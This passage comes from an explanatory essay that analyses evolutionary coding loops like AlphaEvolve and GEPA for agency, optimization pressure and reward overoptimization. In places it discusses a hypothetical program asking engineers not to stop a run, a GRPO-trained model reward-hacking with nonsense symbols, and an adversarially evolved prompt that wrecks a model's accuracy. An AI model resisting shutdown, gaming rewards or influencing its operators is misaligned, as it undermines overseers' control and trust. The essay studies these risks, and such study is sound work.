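Engineers might instead fit the simulator to records of the real data center. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which a recommendation system maximizes clicks as predicted by a model of its users. One of them, Tom Everitt, had proposed this design in earlier work with others, so that the system would have no incentive to manipulate people. But if developers built the model from past user data, it reflects how people react to recommendations. Had people reacted differently, the model and then the recommendations would have been different, so the system does adapt to its influence on people. Similarly, staff who learn how a scheduler treats their jobs may start to describe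 those jobs differently. If engineers refit the simulator to the new records, later programs can benefit from how earlier programs changed people's behavior, even though nobody intended it.

The third option is to run each candidate on the live data center and score the work it gets done. Each program's score then depends on how the real machines respond, so changing their response will change which programs evolve. By the causal test, this makes the loop an agent with respect to the data center. The loop also moves toward control in Demski's sense, because a bad candidate delays real work and, if it leaves a long queue of difficult jobs, puts the next candidate at a disadvantage.

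Physical experiments would have the same effect. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope, but an automated laboratory could mix the chemicals that a candidate specifies and return the yield as a score. The loop's code could be identical to the code that packs circles, but the verdict would change because the user had written a different evaluator.

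### Agency as a matter of degree

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination, rather than giving a yes-or-no definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four to explain which risks are specific to agents.

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. The loop has a great deal of it, because the user states how to score a packing and the loop finds a method.

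Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective. The loop again rates high, because its designers built it to achieve such an objective.

Directness of impact is the degree to which a system affects the world without a person in between. It is very low for circle packing. Chan and colleagues conclude that factory robots that work for long periods without an operator, but affect only the product they are making, are autonomous without having agency. A loop that packs circles for three weeks is similar. *The AI Agent Index* contrasts the direct harm that agents can do with the harm that chatbots do when people act on their output, for example by deploying malicious code. Any harm from an evolved program that someone reviews and installs is of the second kind, but a candidate that the evaluator runs on a live system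 can do harm directly.

Long-term planning is the hardest of the four to judge. Chan and colleagues define it as the degree to which designers or training lead a system to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to make predictions over a long period. AlphaEvolve needed 15 successive changes to evolve its algorithm for multiplying matrices, and each built on earlier ones, so the decisions did depend on one another. The result can look planned, but the controller kept programs because they already scored well or added variety, not because they would make later changes possible.

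*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter list of three "pillars" of agency. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them, and it requires a lasting state to hold the preference. Bengio and his coauthors argue that a system needs all three to pose the danger they fear, which is that people permanently lose control of it, and that removing any one would prevent most such risks.

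The loop has a highly capable language model and a lasting preference for higher scores, so it has two of the three pillars. Its safety depends on the small number of things it can do (its affordances, the third pillar). But Bengio and colleagues caution that an AI system in a sealed computer can still influence the people who operate it. Their own proposal, Scientist AI, is a non-agentic system that would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. They restrict both its affordances and its goal-directedness, so that if one safeguard fails there is a second. By that standard, AlphaEvolve has less protection than FunSearch, which was similarly confined but used small language models with much less general knowledge.

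Bengio and colleagues also describe how someone could accidentally turn a non-agentic AI into an agent. A program repeatedly prompts the AI for what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds the new observations back in. A coding loop has almost this structure. It prompts a language model for a better program, runs that program, and puts the score into a later prompt. The loop is not the agent they describe, because it carries out the answers in a test environment.

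### Verdicts by definition

The table applies each definition to circle packing with an ordinary offline evaluator. The delivered program uses a numerical search routine to place the circles.

| Definition | One model call | The whole loop | The delivered program |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Selection vs Control* | Closer to control: one edit, no second try | Selection | Selection among coordinates |
| *The ground of optimization* | Not clearly an optimizing system | Optimizing system | Optimizing system while it runs |
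| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Not an agent: keeps no objective between calls | Agent with respect to the score | Agent only in a very weak sense |
| Kenton and colleagues | Unclear: depends on what the prompt explains | Agent for the score, not for effects outside the evaluator | Not an agent |
| Chan and colleagues | Some underspecification and goal-directedness | High on both, low on direct impact, little planning | Low on all but goal-directedness |
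| Bengio and colleagues | Intelligent, with a temporary goal and few affordances | Intelligent, with a lasting goal and few affordances | Narrow, with a fixed goal and few affordances |

The last column would differ for other tasks. A program that runs a data center has far more affordances than one that returns 26 circles, and some evolved programs may themselves act as agents.

### An optimizer but not an agent?

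Flint's categories allow for systems that optimize without being agents, and the causal test gives a good reason to put the circle-packing loop among them. Researchers worry about agents partly because almost any goal in the outside world is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. In this loop, neither helps a program beat its rivals as long as the test environment is sealed. If a candidate printed a message asking the engineer not to stop the run, the message wouldn't enlarge any circle. The candidate's score would be the same without it, and the controller would be no more likely to draw the candidate as a parent. Selection would therefore not build up a tendency to write such messages, however many rounds it ran.

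This argument is convincing about the controller and the evaluator, but it leaves out the generator. Demski points out that a good search has to choose its next test well, because each test uses computing time that can't be recovered and the aim is to find a good option quickly. This choice is a control problem inside the selection process, and some algorithms solve it by building a model of how the scores vary. In a coding loop, the rule for drawing parents is simple, which means the language model has to supply much of the skill in choosing what to try. The loop as a whole could therefore be a selection process and still contain a part that behaves like an agent, with the search as its environment.

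The language model may also know about the world outside the search. The factory made no difference in the causal test because no information about it reached the loop, but AlphaEvolve's users can add background to the prompt. If a user wrote that the discs were parts for a weapon, or that the engineers would shut the system down once the score passed 2.636, tendencies from the model's training might lead it to write different programs, even with the same evaluator. Kenton and colleagues remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Freezing the generator's weights stops it from acquiring new tendencies during a run but doesn't remove the ones it already has.

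Anyone with an open copy of the loop could test whether it responds to effects that its evaluator doesn't measure by running it many times with the same evaluator but different descriptions of what the packing is for. If the programs differed systematically between descriptions, the case for calling the loop a mere optimizer would be much weaker. Selection would remove many of the differences that lowered the score, but it wouldn't remove those that had no effect on it. There would be more of these remaining differences if the search relied more on the language model's own choices.

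## How does its optimization pressure compare with reinforcement learning?

Optimization pressure is how far a process pushes its results away from what would have come out without it. The more pressure a loop applies, the more thoroughly it weeds out low-scoring programs and the further it can drift toward unintended ones. For an evolutionary coding loop, the natural baseline is the same language model writing programs without selection, and for reinforcement learning, it is the model before training.

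Researchers usually measure the distance with KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If p(y) is the probability that the baseline produces program y, and q(y) is the probability under selection or training, then

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) ).

For each program, the logarithm measures how many times more likely selection or training has made it, and the sum averages this over the programs the system now produces. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

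Suppose a user keeps asking for circle-packing programs until one scores in the top eighth of what the model tends to write. Each program in the top eighth is now eight times as likely to be the result, and the rest are ruled out, so the divergence from the model's original distribution is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a share w of programs passes the threshold, the divergence is log₂(1/w) bits.

### Keeping the best of n

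A more common rule is to generate n programs and keep the one with the highest score. The divergence follows in three steps:

1. Give each program a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's output that scores no higher. The rank of a random program is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range.
2. The best of n programs ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a random program.
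3. Putting these two densities into the definition gives ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n−1)/n.

| Programs generated (n) | Divergence in nats | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.5 |
| 6,000 | 7.70 | 11.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 18.5 |

For large n, doubling the number of samples adds only about one bit. Klarna's run of nearly 6,000 candidates would have been about 11 bits if it had been one large draw.

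The formula assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same model and prompt, that no two different programs have the same score, and that no program is likely enough to be sampled twice. Many researchers treated it as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1.

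Whole programs are long enough that exact repeats should be fairly rare, but ties in score are common. If many of the model's programs already reach the best packing it can find, the evaluator gives them the same score, and further samples add no optimization pressure.

### Why repeated selection is stronger

Suppose a user can draw 100 samples from the model. Keeping the best of 100 programs gives about 5.2 bits of optimization pressure. The user could instead have the model write 20 edits of the starting program, keep the best, write 20 edits of that one, and so on for five rounds. Each round can add as much as 2.95 bits, so the total can reach about 14.8 bits. Matching that total in a single round would take about 75,000 samples.

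The 14.8 bits are measured against the same chain of edits without selection, in which the model edits the program five times, each time working from the latest version whatever its score. Beirami and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a model that writes text in blocks and keeps the best of n continuations for each block. The total is at most the number of blocks times the value given by the best-of-n formula. The same reasoning applies to successive edits of a program.

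The loop's extra strength comes from keeping each improvement and building on it. Suppose that one edit in 20 improves a packing, and that a very good packing needs five improvements in a row. Without selection, a chain of five edits succeeds once in 3.2 million attempts, so using the 100 samples for 20 such chains succeeds about once in 160,000 tries. With selection after every 20 edits, a round contains at least one improvement 64% of the time, and all five rounds do so 11% of the time.

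The bound also depends on how a user divides the samples. Twenty rounds of best-of-5 would raise it to 23.4 bits, but fifty rounds of best-of-2 would lower it to 13.9. A real loop will usually fall short of such bounds, because the controller doesn't always build on the latest winner and keeps some weaker programs for variety. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in runs of 100 iterations, the median lineage of the best program was only four to six steps long. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices took 15 successive changes. If each had been the best of 100 alternatives, the bound would be 78 bits, and a single round would need about 10²⁴ samples to match it.

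### When the score is only a proxy

More optimization pressure helps in circle packing because the score is exactly what the user wants. Most scores are proxies, which track what people want only up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a system optimizes a proxy too hard.

They worked with reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so one large reward model played the part of the humans and defined the "gold" score. Smaller reward models learned from its choices and served as proxies. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, either by keeping the best of n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. Two curves fitted the results:

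- best of n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. The researchers fitted both coefficients separately for each method, and the values depend on the proxy.

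Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and its gain is gone at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence of that peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They note that the reinforcement-learning curve probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

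Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the two coefficients to different errors in the proxy. If the proxy is the true score plus random noise, some of the optimization pressure selects for lucky noise. When the true score and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, only half of any gain in the proxy is real. A coding loop that times each program once has this problem, because some winners were just lucky in their timing. But such noise only slows the improvement. For the true score to fall, the proxy's error has to grow as the search moves away from familiar cases. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and then reward answers that are far too long. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so people could optimize against them for longer before the true score fell.

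Later work has confirmed that the gain rises and then falls, but the exact curves are less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, but that a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fits about equally well. The choice between a logarithm and a straight line inside the brackets may therefore be weak evidence of how reinforcement learning and best-of-n differ.

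Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Under simplifying assumptions, including true scores that follow a bell curve, they proved that the gain is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true score, K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit and risks making the answers worse. Adding comparisons also helps slowly. If we ignore the constants, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

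The experiment used a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy, though the square root fit significantly better for the larger ones. The results held for best-of-n selection up to 8,192 samples and for an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights samples from a fixed model. No model was actually trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiment supports the limit better for selection than for training.

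These results apply most directly to loops in which a language model scores qualities such as a program's simplicity. An exact evaluator doesn't have to learn from comparisons, so only K limits the gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the gain is at most about 3.4 standard deviations for the best of 1,000 and 5.1 for the best of a million. Hand-written simulators and test suites fall between these two cases. They can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model, but there is no reason to expect the same values of α and β.

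### Comparing selection with training

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the optimization pressure of different methods by their divergence. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n selection to improve the true score, and also more before it overoptimized. A random change to a model can increase the divergence without affecting any score, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by how much the proxy score had risen.

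The theoretical results are similar. For a fixed divergence, multiplying the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its score gives the highest average score. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, best-of-n selection approaches this ideal for long outputs. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that in practice best-of-n has often had a higher win rate against the original model's answers than reinforcement learning at the same divergence. Selection therefore uses a small amount of divergence very efficiently.

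Reinforcement learning can produce much more divergence, though. Picking the best of a set of samples produces divergence that grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty for divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Small changes to a model also add up over a long text. If training shifts a model by an average of 0.05 nats per token (a short piece of text), the shift over a 1,000-token program is about 50 nats, roughly four times the divergence from picking the best of a million programs.

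A coding loop lies between the two. Like reinforcement learning, it builds each step on earlier successes, so its optimization pressure can grow with the number of steps. But it stores those successes in the archive rather than in the model's weights.

An engineer can delete an archive of bad programs, whereas the side effects of training can turn up in any later use of the model. This difference matters more for safety than the exact number of bits, and the KL figures don't show it.

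Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) measured such side effects in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. After each stage, they measured how much the model's answers had shifted on all four tasks. On average, the shift on the other tasks was about 23% of the shift on the task just trained. A bad habit learned from a flawed reward can spread in the same way. Side effects aren't necessarily harmful, and by the end the model had gained 0.8 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and lost 1.3 on a test of following instructions. But they are hard to find by inspection, because even though GRPO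 left about 88% of the weights practically unchanged, it changed close to 500 million others.

The advantage of selection lasts only while the winners stay out of the training data. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta further trained its language model Llama 2 on best-of-n winners. Training on winning evolved programs in the same way would turn selection pressure into training pressure, and a loop that trains its generator during the search does this continuously.

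### Three places where pressure enters a loop

Optimization pressure in the loop acts on three different things: the generator, the programs and the programs' outputs. Treating the loop as one optimizer with one strength hides this distinction.

Training has already put optimization pressure on the generator before the loop starts. This pressure is usually the hardest to measure because it includes everything the developer did to the model, often with rewards that the loop's user has never seen. The best-of-n formula leaves it out because the formula takes the trained model as its baseline.

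During the run, selection acts on candidate programs. The user knows the evaluator and the number of samples, so they can estimate an upper limit on the optimization pressure. Using fewer rounds or samples reduces that pressure.

A candidate program may then run its own search. In search mode, for example, a packing program might spend 1,000 seconds improving an arrangement of circles. This can put far more optimization pressure on the arrangement than selection is likely to put on the programs. A packing of 26 circles consists of 78 numbers, and fixing each to one part in a million takes about 20 bits. The total is roughly 1,500 bits, after adjusting for the fact that the circles are interchangeable. This pressure is harmless because the search can change only where the circles go. The amount of pressure is therefore a poor measure of danger unless one also knows what it acts on.

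The three can also work against each other. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scores usually improves a model's single answers. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a side effect of this training, in which the best of a large number of answers gets worse, presumably because the trained model's answers vary less. It proposes rewarding the model for the best of several attempts instead. Selection may therefore add less when the generator has been through a lot of reinforcement learning, even if the generator's typical program is better. More of the result then depends on the training, which the loop's user can't inspect.

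### Evolving prompts instead of training the model

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares an evolutionary loop with reinforcement learning. GEPA applies the loop to prompts and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It starts with a simple prompt for a system built on a language model and runs the system on a few tasks. A language model then reads a record of the run, including messages such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to the archive.

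The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO on six benchmarks, using Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A rollout is one scored attempt at a task. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, and GEPA had between about 1,800 and 7,100.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
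| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and matched its best validation scores after 243 to 1,179 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to language carrying more information than the single number to which reinforcement learning reduces each attempt, since GEPA's model can read why an attempt failed.

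The comparison probably favors GEPA somewhat. The researchers themselves say that work with GRPO often uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so 24,000 is a modest budget. Reinforcement learning also did clearly better on competition mathematics, where a better prompt may do little for a model that can't yet solve the problems. Still, the results show that a loop can change a system's behavior a great deal in relatively few attempts without changing the model's weights. Its output is also text that people can read and use with other models. Prompts that GEPA evolved for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points.

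Another GEPA experiment shows that choosing parents more greedily doesn't make a loop more effective. On four of the benchmarks, always building on the best prompt so far improved the average score by 6.1 points. GEPA's usual rule, which samples from the prompts that are best on at least one task, improved it by 12.4 points. The greedy version tended to get stuck refining its first good idea.

Optimization pressure can be unsafe even when the model's weights are frozen. With its score reversed to reward instructions that made a model fail, GEPA found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The instruction still described the task correctly and contained everything needed to solve it, but it mixed in trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Most answers then ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A person reading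 the prompt would notice something odd but would be unlikely to guess how much damage it did.

### Evolution strategies are a kind of training

The word "evolution" also appears in the name of a method that does change the weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models. In each round, the method makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. It scores the copies on the task and then moves the original model's weights according to

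θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙ·εₙ,

where θ stands for the weights, N for the number of copies, εₙ for the noise added to copy n, and Zₙ for how far that copy's score was above or below average. The step size α has nothing to do with the α in the overoptimization curves. There is no archive of programs, and the product is a changed model. For safety, evolution strategies therefore belong with reinforcement learning, and good results from them aren't evidence that coding loops are safe.

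We can still learn about optimization pressure from the results. Qiu and colleagues first tested seven models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Evolution strategies raised average accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings and 17.9 for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method.

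They then rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. With little or no penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO sometimes exploited the reward by producing a few nonsensical symbols of about the right length. The researchers saw no such behavior with evolution strategies, which had no penalty. In one comparison, evolution strategies also scored slightly higher than GRPO (0.919 against 0.911) with about half the KL divergence (0.81 against 1.59). The researchers calculated divergence token by token, so these values aren't comparable with the best-of-n figures for whole programs.

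Their explanation is that evolution strategies optimize the average reward of a neighborhood of similar models. A trick that works only for one exact set of weights fails when noise changes them, so it doesn't raise the average. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one simple reward, one model and four runs per setting. By the same reasoning, evolution strategies wouldn't protect against a trick that nearby models can all perform.

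Follow-up studies have found less of an advantage for evolution strategies. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. As training with evolution strategies continued, the model's performance on an unrelated test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10%, while with GRPO it stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies did better than GRPO on all four of their tasks when run for 300 rounds, but training on the tasks in sequence damaged what the model had learned earlier. With 100 rounds per task, the damage was smaller, but general knowledge still fell by 3.7 percentage points.

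Hoy and colleagues also found that evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO for similar accuracy. Most of the movement was a random walk in directions that hardly affected the task, so distance from the original model doesn't measure how hard a method has optimized. Both follow-ups concern accuracy and forgetting, so they don't contradict the finding about reward hacking. But a method that is less likely to exploit its reward may still change the model more in ways nobody asked for.

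## How much of the search is done by selection, and how much by the language model?

A coding loop can reach a good program because the controller keeps building on the best candidates, or because the language model writes good candidates in the first place. If good programs come mostly from selection, a safety argument can concentrate on the evaluator and the controller, which people can read, but if they come mostly from the language model, the argument has to cover the model's training, which the loop's user usually can't inspect. Several groups have tried to separate the two contributions by removing or weakening one of them.

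### Searching without choosing parents by score

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Independent sampling generates programs from the same prompt every time and keeps the best one (best-of-n selection). Sequential conditioned sampling starts by generating 20 programs from one prompt. It then picks three at random, regardless of score, from those that ran without errors, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and generates 20 more. After ten rounds it starts over.

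Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, enough for 500 to 800 iterations of ShinkaEvolve. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. The table shows five of the nine problems. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, and its users probably gave it more guidance.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
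|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

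The exact counts are uncertain, because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. In a separate test on circle packing, ShinkaEvolve found its best known result in all three runs with a prompt that included many expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The comparison doesn't look biased against ShinkaEvolve, though. One of the researchers works at Sakana AI, which built it, and the team adjusted its settings because it wasn't competitive with the defaults.

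The simple methods also did well on other tasks. With 50 programs per problem, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems from programming contests. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialized loop, in six, but independent sampling did so in only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first try, so the researchers had to let the model debug them.

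How people posed a problem could matter more than which method they used. In the uncertainty inequality problem, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. The best value before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and every method in the comparison lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed functions with eight terms instead of four and rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors. With these changes, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one from search alone. None of the loops could have made these changes themselves, because the evaluator fixes which functions a program may return.

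AlphaEvolve stayed far ahead on the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It reached 593, one more than the previous record. A larger budget and better guidance may explain part of the gap. Gideoni and colleagues also point out that language models tend to list the spheres' positions directly instead of extending a known construction, so step-by-step improvement should help. That can't be the whole explanation, because sequential conditioned sampling did no better here than independent sampling.

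The way AlphaEvolve's users scored the problem probably helped too. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres in advance and penalized each pair for how much they overlapped. A program could therefore improve its score by moving two overlapping spheres slightly apart, even if the arrangement was still invalid, whereas a score based only on the number of valid spheres would give no credit for this. In search mode, each new program could also start from the best arrangement found so far.

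### What happens inside a run

Pelleriti and colleagues studied how programs changed during 121 runs across four loops, five language models and 16 tasks. The best programs had short lineages, with a median of four steps on programming-contest problems and six on mathematical ones. In a typical run, then, more than 90 of the 100 proposals were not ancestors of the winner. Some of them may still have served as inspiration in later prompts, but the winner had come through only a few rounds of selection.

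About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. A generator that keeps no memory between calls has no record of what an earlier call removed unless the prompt includes it. The repetition also suggests that the models strongly tend to write certain code, and that a few rounds of selection don't overcome this tendency.

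In another test, researchers took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program during a run and sent each one to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran and almost never matched the original code, and their median score was 76% of the original's. Because the prompt included a parent that selection had already favored, this result doesn't show that the model could have produced most of the gain at any time. If the parent scored 95% as much as the breakthrough, a program scoring 76% was worse than its parent. We would also expect this result if breakthroughs were partly lucky samples that the archive then preserved.

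In the final test, a language model picked out the adjustable numbers in a program from the middle of a run, and a standard tuning method tried 24 settings for them. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. It also matched or beat the full run's best score on 13 of the 15 programs where the researchers compared the two. In the most extreme case, tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886, while the full run had reached 0.521. Late progress on these mathematical problems thus often came from adjusting constants, which requires neither a language model nor an archive. Because the tuning started from programs the loop had already built, the test doesn't show how the loop found their structure.

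Adjusting constants was the most common kind of edit, but other kinds were more likely to raise the score. Replacing a core part of the algorithm had about 1.5 times the odds of an improvement, and adding or removing a software library had about 3.6 times the odds. The second figure is based on only 104 edits, and the automatic labeling handled that category poorly. Both kinds of edit depend on knowing which algorithms and libraries exist, and that knowledge comes mostly from the model's training.

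### Experiments in which selection matters

Novikov and colleagues reached a different result with AlphaEvolve itself. They removed one part at a time and reran the system on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. Without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time, and results were significantly worse on both problems. Results were also worse when they left background information out of the prompt and, on matrix multiplication, when they used only a small language model. Both selection and the model therefore contributed. The evidence is limited to two problems and three runs per setting, and both problems probably reward gradual improvement.

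Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, ran a larger test, mostly on prompts but with two coding tasks. They compared a loop that always edited the best candidate so far with one that returned to the starting candidate each time. Building on the best candidate gave higher accuracy on unseen examples, by an average of 23.8 percentage points across seven tasks. The lead was still 15.7 points when the restarting loop received a summary of all its failures and the other loop saw only four failures. On three tasks, using a larger model to write proposals brought no clear gain.

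Most of these tasks favored gradual learning by design. The starting prompt left out rules that appeared only in the feedback, such as the names of 12 categories or a company's refund policy. No model could have learned these rules in training, so a loop that kept each rule it found had an obvious advantage.

Smaller comparisons also provide evidence that feedback can help. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide up the capacity of a mobile network. Each method had 64 proposals from the same small model. Prompting alone gained little after the first few programs, while the evolutionary versions kept improving. *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024), an earlier benchmark with nine language models, also concluded that evolutionary search was important.

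*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential conditioned sampling with a new way to use the scores. A language model compares programs and looks for ideas that separate good ones from bad ones, such as a particular optimization step. The controller requests programs that use the ideas that have worked best, but reserves some attempts for random exploration. On 11 mathematical tasks with 200 programs each, this beat both ShinkaEvolve and plain sequential conditioned sampling in most settings. Scores can therefore improve the search, but because a language model interprets them here, its contribution is hard to separate from that of selection.

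### Keeping the loop and changing the model

To test how much the language model matters, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with different ones. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much as the cheap one per unit of text it read and 30 times as much per unit it wrote. On a fairly simple problem from mathematical analysis, the cheap model's attempts were weaker, but it did equally well with about twice as many calls, at a lower total cost. Many runs with the cheapest model beat the published record for a few dollars in total.

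On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. The task was to find a Nikodym set with as few points as possible. This is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. But some runs with expensive models improved when a cheaper model wrote some of the programs. The researchers suggest that the cheaper model added variety, so there was a wider range of programs to select from.

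On the same problem, information in the prompt improved the results. In a two-dimensional grid with q points along each side, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only on the order of q·log q of the q² points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, without showing it how. It quickly found sets that left out a constant fraction of that number, and eventually all of it. The scoring was the same in both experiments, so the improvement came from how the language model used the hint.

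### Why the results disagree

The experiments removed different parts of the evolutionary loop. AlphaEvolve without evolution never built on new programs, nor did Yang and Shi's restarting version. Sequential conditioned sampling builds on earlier programs but chooses among them without using their scores. Its success suggests that choosing parents by score is sometimes unnecessary, though building on earlier programs may still help. Independent sampling neither builds on earlier programs nor uses their scores, and it did somewhat worse, with an average rank of 2.3 on the nine problems, compared with 1.8 for sequential conditioned sampling and 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve.

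The type of problem is probably the main reason for the disagreement. For circle packing, a model already knows standard optimization routines, and one program that uses them well achieves most of the possible improvement, so the evaluator is needed mainly to identify a good program. In Yang and Shi's tasks, the evaluator is the only source of the missing rules, so the search has to accumulate information about them. Matrix multiplication may lie between the two, since AlphaEvolve used known optimization techniques but needed 15 successive changes to combine them.

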